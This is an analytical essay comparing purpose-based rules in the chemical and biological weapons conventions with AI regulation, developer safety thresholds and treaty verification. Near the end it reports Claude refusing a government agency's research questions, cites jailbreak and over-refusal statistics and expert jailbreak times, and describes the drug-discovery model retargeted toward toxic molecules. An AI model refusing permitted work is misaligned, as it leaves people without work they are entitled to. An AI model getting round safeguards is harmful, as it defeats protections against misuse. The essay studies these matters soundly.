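That view leaves out the risk of error, which mattered in both Iraq in 2002–03 and Sudan. Informants can invent things, and accounts can have gaps because old paperwork was burned. Visits did better at exposing false accusations than at exposing hidden programmes, so a policy of relying only on insiders and accounts would have given up the best protection for the innocent. The inspectors who returned to Iraq were right to report no active programme, and reporters with no training in chemistry damaged the case against Al Shifa in a few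 days.

These kinds of evidence also overlap somewhat. The Khan Shaykhun finding depended on both an attack and samples from an earlier inspection. Iraq's missing growth medium mattered partly because inspectors had looked for it in the warehouses. In the Soviet case, Pasechnik told the visitors where to go, and physical evidence from Stepnogorsk later supported what Alibek had said. The convincing findings nearly always combined at least two independent kinds of evidence. The worst mistake, at Al Shifa, relied on one sample that nobody else could examine.

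Four countries are too few to give reliable rates, and the selection is biased. It leaves out any programme that stayed hidden and the many suspicions that officials quietly dropped after one reassuring visit. The cases may therefore overstate how often the truth is discovered and understate how often visits help.

They also had unusual political circumstances. The Soviet Union collapsed, Iraq lost a war and lived under sanctions, and rebels overthrew Assad. Much of the best evidence came from governments that had lost the power to hide it or had never wanted to. In 2026 Syrian officials are helping inspectors search sites that the Assad government concealed. Russia's government has not broken with its predecessors' secrecy in this way, and its military laboratories are still closed to inspectors.

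## What happens when states disagree about which purposes are permitted?

Governments sometimes agree on what someone did with a chemical or germ but disagree about whether the treaty permits its purpose. Neither convention has its own court. Two states can take a dispute over the Chemical Weapons Convention to the International Court of Justice, but only if both consent. In practice, states take these disputes to whatever body will hear them, and sometimes there may be none.

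### Knockout gas in a Moscow theatre

On 23 October 2002, about forty armed Chechen militants seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 people inside and rigged it with explosives. Early on 26 October, Russian forces pumped an aerosol through the ventilation system, waited for it to take effect, then stormed the building and killed all the militants. About 130 hostages, roughly one in seven, also died, most of them from the aerosol.

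Russia's health minister said the aerosol was based on derivatives of fentanyl, an opioid painkiller, and was not lethal in itself. His government never published the formula. In 2012 chemists at Porton Down, Britain's defence laboratory, reported traces of carfentanil and remifentanil on the clothes of two British survivors, and a breakdown product of carfentanil in a third survivor's urine. Surgeons use remifentanil as an anaesthetic and vets use carfentanil to sedate elephants, but either drug can stop a person's breathing.

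The chemical convention permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control". Freeing hostages is police work, so the legal question is which chemicals the police may use for it. According to the OPCW, the convention does not mention chemicals that act on the central nervous system, as these opioids do, but the general purpose criterion still applies to any that are toxic chemicals.

On a broad reading, police may use any chemical outside Schedule 1 if the type and quantity suit the task. The word "including" supports this reading because it implies that law enforcement covers more than riot control. Eight years before the siege, Chayes, Meselson and Smith argued for a narrower reading in the statement that the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations later printed. They thought that riot control agents, whose effects wear off quickly, were the only type of chemical suitable for law enforcement,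 except for carrying out a court's sentence, as in an execution by lethal injection.

Their argument from consequences is stronger than their argument from the text. States must declare which chemicals they hold "for riot control purposes", but not those they hold for other police work. A government could therefore stock a new incapacitating drug for its police without telling anyone what it was. Other governments would suspect that the drug was meant as a weapon and might start similar programmes. Several states were already developing such drugs in 1994. Chayes, Meselson and Smith insisted that no state could decide for itself whether its purposes were permitted, since it could then stretch "medical" or "law enforcement" to cover almost anything.

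The types and quantities test may not settle the Moscow case. A chemical that kills one in seven of the people it is meant to help rescue looks like the wrong type, but Russia could reply that the militants' bombs might have killed far more, and that faster medical care would have saved many of those who died.

No government formally challenged Russia under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Survivors and relatives took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2011. The court accepted the decision to use the gas, because the threat to the hostages was real and urgent. But it held that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue and medical care badly and by failing to investigate properly afterwards. The court was applying the European human rights convention, so its judgment did not settle whether the gas was a chemical weapon.

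### The 2021 decision

OPCW members took nineteen years to answer the question. Switzerland proposed wording on incapacitating agents for the final document of the 2013 review conference, but it was dropped in a bargain over Syria. According to Arms Control Law, one Western ambassador could not get instructions from his capital in time and had to decide for himself. He accepted weak language on Syria's chemical attacks and, after consulting Switzerland, gave up the Swiss passage, partly because members could return to the subject later.

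On 1 December 2021, states disagreed about whether to treat the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system as "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". Australia, Switzerland and the United States had led the proposal to do so, and the OPCW's conference of member states adopted it by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. Supporters relied partly on the medical evidence. A dose that puts one person to sleep may kill another, and nobody can control how much each person in a crowded room inhales.

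Opponents, including Russia, China and Iran, complained that the decision did not define the chemicals precisely, that members should have sought consensus, and that the decision in effect amended the treaty without using the amendment procedure. The last objection has some force, because a single negative vote at an amendment conference defeats an amendment, and this decision drew ten. The sponsors answered that they were interpreting words already in the treaty, which a two-thirds majority can do.

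It remains unclear whether the decision binds the states that voted against it. International law gives weight to a later agreement among a treaty's parties about its meaning, but a vote with ten objectors is hard to describe as an agreement among all the parties. Even so, a government that repeated the Moscow operation would now find it much harder to claim that the law was unsettled.

The decision also affects stockpiles, because if spraying these drugs at people is not law enforcement, any that police keep for that use are chemical weapons. But the decision does not cover drugs that police might inject or fire in darts, or affect hospital anaesthetics.

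### Tear gas, lawful for police and banned in war

The law enforcement exemption allows police to use tear gas, but Article I forbids states from using riot control agents "as a method of warfare". The convention defines these agents as unscheduled chemicals that rapidly cause irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends, but it does not define "method of warfare".

In 1994 the American ambassador Stephen Ledogar told the Senate that riot control agents were not chemical weapons, because the convention dealt with them separately. On this view, a state could store any number of tear-gas shells as long as it never fired them in war. Chayes, Meselson and Smith replied that the separate clause only repeated a rule that was already implicit. The drafters included it to settle the question because the United States had claimed that the 1925 Geneva Protocol did not cover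 tear gas. Older history also counts against Ledogar's view. According to Arms Control Law, diplomats preparing a disarmament conference around 1930 refused to make lethality the test of a chemical weapon, because they wanted the definition to include irritants.

The United States still had Executive Order 11850, issued in 1975, which allowed its forces to use riot control agents in war "in defensive military modes to save lives". Chayes, Meselson and Smith compared the order's four examples with their own rule. Under that rule, any use against enemy combatants is a method of warfare, whatever the motive, while use against other people is one only if it is meant to advance a specific military objective.

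| Use in the American order | Would their rule allow it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling rioting prisoners of war | Yes | Prisoners are not combatants, and the military benefit is remote |
| Dispersing civilians who screen an attack | No | The gas strips enemy soldiers of their cover |
| Rescuing aircrew or recapturing prisoners in remote areas | Sometimes | Nobody may use it on enemy combatants |
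| Protecting convoys behind the lines | Sometimes | It depends on whether the attackers belong to a force fighting a war |

Their rule for combatants deliberately ignores purpose. They accepted that someone might occasionally gas enemy soldiers only to spare their lives, but thought it better to forbid those few cases than to encourage "self-serving claims" about intentions. The US Senate, by contrast, approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 on the condition that the president leave Executive Order 11850 unchanged. American policy therefore still allows riot control agents to be used against human shields, which this rule forbids.

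### Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using toxic chemicals during their war. In May 2024 the OPCW called the evidence from both sides "insufficiently substantiated", The Kyiv Independent reported. Ukraine then began giving the OPCW samples. Ukrainian officials said one set came from a trench near Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, after an attack on 20 September 2024. According to the OPCW (2024), two laboratories independently found the tear gas CS in a grenade from the trench and in the soil beside it.

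Ukraine published its own investigation of this attack on 17 November 2026. It was the first to link the gas to the Russian military, according to the Associated Press report *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026). The investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they said showed a drone dropping a tear-gas grenade on Ukrainian soldiers. Ukraine says Russian forces use the gas to drive soldiers out of trenches and buildings and attack them in the open.

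The investigators also traced such grenades to a Russian state-owned arms company, which mass-produces them and sends them to a military arsenal that supplies units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. Russia may lawfully own tear-gas grenades for its police, so finding one proves little about purpose. A regular supply to front-line troops, if the report is right, would be good evidence that Russia holds at least part of its stock for war. On Chayes, Meselson and Smith's reading, that part would be a chemical weapon before anybody used it.

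The OPCW's laboratories identified the CS, and its staff gave Ukraine expert advice and confirmed that Ukraine's handling of evidence met the organisation's standards, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. The OPCW has not itself concluded that Russia was responsible. Ukraine's own count is 14,189 cases since February 2023, after which 3,664 soldiers sought medical help, according to UA.News' *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy* (2026). The November investigation covers only one case.

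Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's representative at the OPCW, said the 79-page report was based on a "fabricated publication" from a fake Telegram channel that no longer exists, and that nobody could confirm or refute the material, according to TASS's *Russian experts could evaluate Kiev's report on chemical incidents if warranted*. The video is harder to check now that the channel is gone, but that does not explain the CS in the trench. Russia had earlier disputed that part of the evidence in a diplomatic note that alleged discrepancies in the OPCW's second report and questioned the chain of custody, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*.

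Tarabrin also accuses Ukraine of using riot control agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. He says Russia asked the OPCW for help in July 2025 (TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*). Ukraine (2025) has denied that its forces use riot control agents against Russia.

In these exchanges Russia disputes the facts and does not claim that gassing soldiers in trenches would be lawful. Russia calls the war a "special military operation" and claims several Ukrainian regions as its own territory, so it could have tried to argue that the fighting there is law enforcement. Chayes, Meselson and Smith anticipated that argument. They held that an action that would otherwise be a method of warfare cannot count as law enforcement, because if it could, any government fighting a civil war could gas rebels as criminals. In any case, Illinka is outside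 the regions that Russia claims to have annexed.

So far governments have responded politically. On 25 November officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using tear gas and asked the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. The day before, Russia had failed to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. In 2023 it had missed by a single vote (TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections*). Many governments have evidently lost confidence in Russia, but a secret vote on council seats doesn't settle the dispute over tear gas.

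### When does defence against germs become a weapons programme?

The biological convention's equivalent of the law enforcement exemption is "protective" work. On 4 September 2001, six weeks after the United States rejected the verification protocol, *The New York Times* disclosed three secret American projects:

- In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it would spread an agent.
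- In Bacchus, the Pentagon built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same without anyone noticing. The plant made only harmless stand-ins.
- In Jefferson, defence intelligence officials planned to recreate a genetically altered anthrax strain that Russian scientists had made, and to test the American vaccine against it.

The American government did not deny the projects. It argued that they were protective because nobody can prepare for a weapon without understanding it. This argument is convincing for Project Jefferson if the laboratory made only as much anthrax as the vaccine tests needed. It is also fairly convincing for Project Bacchus.

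Clear Vision is harder to defend, because the exemption for protective work covers only agents and toxins. The clause on weapons and equipment has no such exemption and depends on design. Some American officials had worried that the bomblet violated the treaty. Its defenders said that the CIA's version was for testing and lacked a fuse and other parts of a working bomb. The missing parts help their case more than the purpose of the tests does, because a faithful copy of a weapon has the same design no matter who builds it.

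A Russian general had given much the same explanation for the copied American germ bombs at Compound 19. Anyone who accepts the American explanation but rejects the Russian one needs a reason. There are good reasons, above all the production plant at Stepnogorsk, but they come from evidence about the rest of the Soviet programme, not from the bombs.

No international body ruled on the American projects, and no state lodged a formal complaint. The attacks of 11 September came a week later, followed by letters containing anthrax, and governments became much more interested in biodefence. The United States had left the projects out of its annual declarations to other members. Declaring them would have made the protective explanation easier to believe, though it would not have settled the legal question.

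### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia accused it of running a military biological programme with American money. The two sides agreed on much of what had happened. Since 2005 the US Defense Department had paid for equipment and better security at Ukrainian public health and veterinary laboratories. Some of the laboratories kept dangerous germs, and researchers studied diseases that birds and bats carry. Russia called this weapons work, while Ukraine and the United States called it disease control.

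Russia brought the matter to the Security Council several times that spring. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine but had no mandate or capacity to investigate. Russia then requested a formal meeting of the convention's members, which took place in Geneva that September. It was the second such meeting, after one in 1997 on Cuba's claim that an American aircraft had spread crop pests. Ukraine and the United States answered Russia's questions. Many delegations found the answers satisfactory, but Russia did not, and the meeting ended without consensus.

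Russia then became the first state to use the convention's procedure for complaining to the Security Council, and proposed that the Council set up a commission to investigate. On 2 November 2022 only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes to pass, and even with nine, a vote against by any one of the three opponents would have vetoed it.

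Russia's case was weak. Its main indicators were military funding and the presence of dangerous germs, which are common in lawful laboratories, and it did not show that any laboratory held germs of a type or quantity that disease control could not justify. But the procedure did not clear Ukraine. The Geneva meeting could only record a disagreement, and the Council voted on whether to investigate, not on whether the complaint was true. Russia could therefore keep saying that nobody had answered its complaint, while Ukraine had no finding to cite in its defense.

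### Bond v. United States

In 1998 the United States passed a law to apply the chemical convention to private individuals, copying the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon almost word for word. The law led to a case that the treaty's negotiators probably did not foresee.

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her close friend Myrlinda Haynes pregnant. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer and bought potassium dichromate, a chemical used in photography, from Amazon. Over several months she spread the chemicals on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. She hoped to give Haynes a rash, and Haynes once suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

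Applied literally, the definition covers what she did. Neither substance is on a schedule, but both can seriously harm people, and revenge on a rival is not a peaceful purpose.

In June 2014 all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that the conviction could not stand, but they disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six of them. American states normally deal with local crimes, and the Court expects Congress to say so clearly if it wants to change that. Roberts found that it had not. Read literally, the definition would cover a parent who thought of poisoning the family goldfish with vinegar. He took this improbable breadth as a sign of ambiguity and turned to the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon", which few people would apply to what Bond did. He wrote that preventing chemical warfare did not require the federal government to "reach into the kitchen cupboard". He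 left room for prosecutions over assassinations, terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering, and he declined to interpret the convention itself.

Justice Antonin Scalia thought the majority had ignored the statute's text. The statute defined "chemical weapon", Bond's conduct plainly met the definition, and he argued that a court should not use the ordinary meaning of a phrase to make its statutory definition unclear. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined that part of his opinion. Scalia would have reversed Bond's conviction on constitutional grounds instead. He argued that the president and Senate may make treaties, but that a treaty does not give Congress power over local crimes that Congress would otherwise lack. This view required rejecting a 1920 Supreme Court precedent, and only Thomas joined that part.

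Scalia had the better reading of the definition, because its drafters had deliberately abandoned the ordinary idea of a chemical weapon. Roberts reached a sensible result for Bond, but he brought that idea back, and prosecutors now have to guess how serious a poisoning must be before it counts as a chemical weapons offense. Governments that copy the treaty's definition into their laws so that courts everywhere will apply the same one may therefore find that courts still apply different ones.

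### Why the exceptions attract the arguments

Because the definitions cover nearly every harmful substance, a government that wants to use one gains little by arguing that it is harmless or unlisted. A stronger argument is that its purpose is law enforcement or protection. The states that interpret those terms include some that have their own activities to defend.

Members can later narrow an exception by making rules about conduct. The 2021 decision applies to spraying a drug at people, and Chayes, Meselson and Smith's rule applies to using gas on enemy soldiers. An investigator can establish that either act happened without knowing what the user intended. The exception for protective research is harder to narrow this way, because a defender and an attacker may carry out the same experiment.

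## Do today's rules on AI restrict purposes or capabilities?

Today's rules on AI restrict both purposes and capabilities. Outright bans mostly depend on what somebody uses a system for. Capability thresholds, which are rules triggered by what a system can do or by a stand-in such as the amount of computation used to train it, mostly add duties such as testing and security. This division resembles the one between the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban and its schedules.

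| Rule | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU prohibited practices | Purpose, and sometimes effect | A ban |
| EU high-risk systems | Mainly the use the provider intends | Duties such as risk management and record-keeping |
| EU systemic-risk models | Capability, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Testing, security and incident reports |
| Developers' safety thresholds | Capability in the developer's own tests | Stronger safeguards or a delayed release |
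| Company usage policies | The user's purpose | A refusal or a closed account |

### Purposes in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts both purposes and capabilities. Article 5 (current version in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II*) lists prohibited practices. Nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality, or to build facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet. Employers may not use it to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer might therefore be allowed to use the same camera and software to spot panic at a dangerous plant but not to check whether sales staff seem enthusiastic.

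The ban on manipulation relies less on purpose. It covers manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting people's decisions in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A regulator who can't prove that a company intended this distortion can instead show that its techniques had that effect.

A larger group of systems, called high-risk, is lawful but carries extra duties. This group includes software for sorting job applications. A system's classification depends largely on its "intended purpose", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Because the intended purpose is written down, it is easy to prove, but the provider decides what those documents say. The 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the high-risk duties to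 December 2027 at the earliest. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* records that in May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on classifying these systems.

The amendment also limits a provider's control over how its product is classified. A component has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. But a separate paragraph covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a manufacturer could not avoid the rules by describing a brake controller as a convenience feature.

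### A ban that combines purpose and capability

The newest prohibition, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets different tests for the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it.

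A supplier breaks the rule if the system is intended to produce such material. A supplier also breaks it if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical changes. A user breaks the rule only by using the system for the forbidden purpose, so producing the material by accident or doing lawful work with a badly protected system does not break it.

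This partly solves the problem of a supplier that doesn't know its users' purposes, because the supplier has to foresee the likely ones and take precautions. The amendment explicitly leaves companies free to develop the underlying technical capability, whereas the weapons conventions ban development for a forbidden purpose. It also exempts legitimate testing of whether a system complies, much as the conventions exempt protective work.

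The drawback is that the standard for safeguards is vague. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely, and a court will eventually have to decide what counts as sufficient. The Commission has published draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The Act's definition of a user excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so prosecuting them depends on ordinary criminal law.

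Enforcement started slowly. On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular sites for digitally undressing people were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but difficulty proving intent can't explain why these sites stayed online, because they advertise their purpose.

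### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

The Act's main capability rule applies to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. A model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of 27 July 2026) presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations) meets this test. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure. The provider of a designated or presumed systemic-risk model may still sell it, but must assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

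A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is 10 per cent below the threshold. Trained on 17 trillion tokens, the same model would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold, though nobody would expect it to be noticeably more dangerous. The Act's preamble, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes compute as one of several approximations for capability. It also counts the compute used in later work, such as fine-tuning, towards the total.

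Compute has advantages as a trigger. A company can estimate it before training starts, and any dispute about the figure is over arithmetic. The threshold also leaves out small firms, since the European Commission estimated that training a model of this size would cost tens of millions of euros.

But the compute threshold goes out of date as methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, one that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ in two years, well under the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary, but the July 2026 text still has the original one. The definition of high-impact capabilities has a less obvious problem. It compares a model with the best ones available, so a model can fall in the ranking without becoming any safer.

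In June 2026 the US government briefly used something closer to a list. Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. Somebody would have to keep such a list up to date, as with the chemical schedules.

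### The drug-discovery model

Compute thresholds also miss small, specialised models. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an example. A small American company had software that proposed new molecules as possible medicines, rewarding those that seemed likely to treat a disease and penalising those that seemed likely to be toxic. For a Swiss conference on how new technology might affect the weapons conventions, the company's researchers changed the scoring to reward toxicity.

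In less than six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the score threshold the researchers had chosen. They included VX and other known chemical weapons, along with many molecules that were new to the researchers. The researchers made none of them. A molecule that scores well on a computer may be unstable, impossible to make or much less toxic than predicted, so the experiment was a long way from producing a weapon.

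The case still illustrates dual-use software well, because the company needed no new model to search for poisons. A ban on the capability would also have stopped the search for medicines. The Act's systemic-risk rules would not apply, since the model does one kind of task and needed little compute. The company's documents would have accurately listed the model's intended purpose as drug discovery. If a government ran the same search as part of a weapons programme, the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on development could apply, but an outsider would struggle to detect the search.

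### Why general-purpose models are harder still

The drug company knew what its software was for, but the provider of a general-purpose model releases it to people with millions of different purposes, most of which they haven't formed yet. The same person may use one account to get help with a school chemistry lesson and, days later, with a poisoning.

This makes "intended purpose" an awkward test. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, told CEE Legal Matters that a provider could argue that it had not designed its system for a high-risk use, even if it had failed to prevent that use. The argument would fail if the provider's documents mentioned the high-risk use. Her reading seems legally correct, but it gives providers a reason to keep their documents vague.

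The types and quantities test has no obvious equivalent for AI. Any user, whether a teacher or an attacker, needs only one copy of a model, or none if it runs on the provider's computers.

### Developers' own thresholds

The leading AI companies have set their own capability thresholds for chemical, biological and cyber risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help people with only basic relevant training create known threats. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. In cybersecurity, a model also reaches Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

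In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known weapons and help with new ones. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

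These thresholds measure danger more closely than a count of operations does, because they depend on tests of what the model can do. They are also easier to dispute, because what counts as "meaningful" help is a matter of judgement. The company selling the model makes that judgement and can rewrite the threshold. A government can also change a compute threshold, but it has to do so in public.

### How companies estimate a user's purpose

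Once a model crosses a threshold, the company usually tries to work out who should have the capability rather than withdrawing it from everyone. Usage policies, the terms that customers accept, forbid purposes such as making weapons or breaking into other people's computers. To apply them, companies train models to refuse suspicious requests and run separate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. They also monitor accounts, because a series of harmless-looking questions can add up to a worrying project.

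None of this helps much when an honest user and an attacker would ask for the same thing. A security engineer testing her employer's network may need the same code as someone trying to break into it. Companies therefore also use vetted access, in which customers prove who they are and explain their work before getting a less restricted version of the model.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model whose underlying capability is the same for everyone but whose restrictions depend on what the company believes about the customer. Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards for different users. OpenAI's public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of approved testers can use its full cyber capabilities.

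Vetting provides better evidence of purpose than a single request does, because a vetter can check the applicant's employer and project. But it establishes purpose only at the time of the check. Someone can later steal an approved account, or an approved employee's intentions can change. Vetting also favours large institutions over independent researchers who have a good reason for access but no institution to vouch for them.

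### How often do they get it wrong?

Early safeguards blocked many harmless requests. For *XSTest*, Röttger and colleagues (2024) wrote 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. One version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of them.

Later filters did much better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 10,000 artificially generated jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, on an Anthropic model. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

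If that increase was real, it would still matter for a large service. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day, of which 100 are jailbreak attempts like those in the test. The filters would stop about 96 and miss four. They would also refuse about 38,000 other conversations, nearly all of them innocent. As with the suspicious factories, we could infer very little about a person from a refusal alone.

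Determined experts are also better at getting past safeguards than artificial prompts are. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it tested. However, its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later, an increase that would deter casual users more than patient ones.

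All these tests are limited because they measure how well a model judges the content of a request, not the purpose of the user. Researchers decide in advance which prompts are harmful, then count how many the model refuses. Nobody can calculate how often a company misjudges real users' purposes, because their true purposes are unknown.

### When the user is a government

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested whether a supplier can hold a government to a list of permitted purposes. According to Harris and Cho, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had asked for two exceptions to the military's use of its Claude models: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered current models too unreliable for such weapons, and it considered the surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Only the surveillance objection is purely about purpose,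 because the weapons objection would disappear if the models became reliable enough.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged both designations in court and has won one case and lost the other.

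In August a federal court in California ruled that the first designation was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. The California court found that the law behind the first designation required a bad motive and that Anthropic had none, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Washington majority held that the law behind the second required no hostile intent, only a reasonable finding that Claude could be a risk. The dissenting judge thought that both laws required malice.

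The government's evidence in Washington included routine effects of Anthropic's usage policy. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms. The Defense Department feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

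Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign suppliers (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Reuters). It also warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The supply-risk designation remained in force in November.

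The dispute was about procurement law and the company's constitutional rights, so the rulings don't determine which military uses of AI are permissible. A supplier's usage policy can't determine that for a government either, because the supplier's main sanction is to withhold its product, and a large customer can go to other suppliers. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from Google, xAI and six other technology companies in its classified systems.

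## Could a purpose-based AI treaty be verified?

Inspectors could probably check compliance with some rules about large AI systems, such as a limit on the computation used to train them. They would find it much harder to check what a government wants a system for. States have not agreed on any AI treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the evidence comes from proposals and early tests of monitoring equipment.

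### The chemical convention's parts, applied to AI

An AI treaty modeled on these conventions would ban developing or keeping any AI system for a forbidden purpose, such as designing a nerve agent. In place of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals, it would use thresholds for training compute or for scores in tests of dangerous capabilities. These thresholds would determine what a state has to declare but wouldn't limit what it may have.

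| Chemical convention | AI version | What an inspector could observe | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by purpose | No AI for designing weapons agents | Training data, usage records, plans, staff testimony | Purpose, if the evidence is genuine |
| Schedules | Compute or capability thresholds | Number of chips, running time, evaluation results | Capability |
| Declarations | Reports of data centres and large training runs | Chip registries, power use, saved training records | Capability and scale |
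| Routine inspection | Visits to declared data centres, or permanent meters | Power draw, serial numbers, re-run samples of the work | Whether the declaration is accurate |
| Challenge inspection | Short-notice access to a suspected site | Undeclared chips, cooling and power equipment | Concealment |

A high score in a biology test shows that a model could help somebody make a pathogen, and the score would be the same whether a hospital or a weapons programme owned the model. Usage records come closest to showing purpose. If a government laboratory asked a model month after month how to make a virus resist a vaccine, the laboratory would have to explain why, though biodefence research might involve the same questions.

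An AI treaty's members could update compute thresholds faster than the OPCW's members updated the schedules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a panel of experts that would adjust the threshold whenever a new model matched an older one's test scores with less compute. If developers could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using half as many, the panel might halve the threshold. The threshold would need a safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

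Challenge inspections would work better on buildings than on software. A government could not hide a data centre with thousands of chips in the roughly five days that the chemical convention's timetable can allow. But it could erase a model in minutes, without leaving traces like those sarin leaves in soil. Inspectors would therefore need records that the operator could not alter or delete.

### Telling what a chip is doing without reading its work

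Few governments would let foreign inspectors read their models and code, so researchers have tried to identify what a chip is doing without that access. They mostly try to distinguish training, which builds or changes a model, from inference, which runs a finished one. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggested that cloud companies could roughly classify customers' workloads using data they already collect for billing, and compare the results with what customers declare. This is useful for checking customers, but a government that runs its own data centre could supply false data.

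An outside sensor is harder to fool. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia AI chip and recorded the current while the chip ran seventeen language models and twenty-five other workloads. From five seconds of recording, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was recognisable mainly from the step that updates the model's parameters, which inference lacks.

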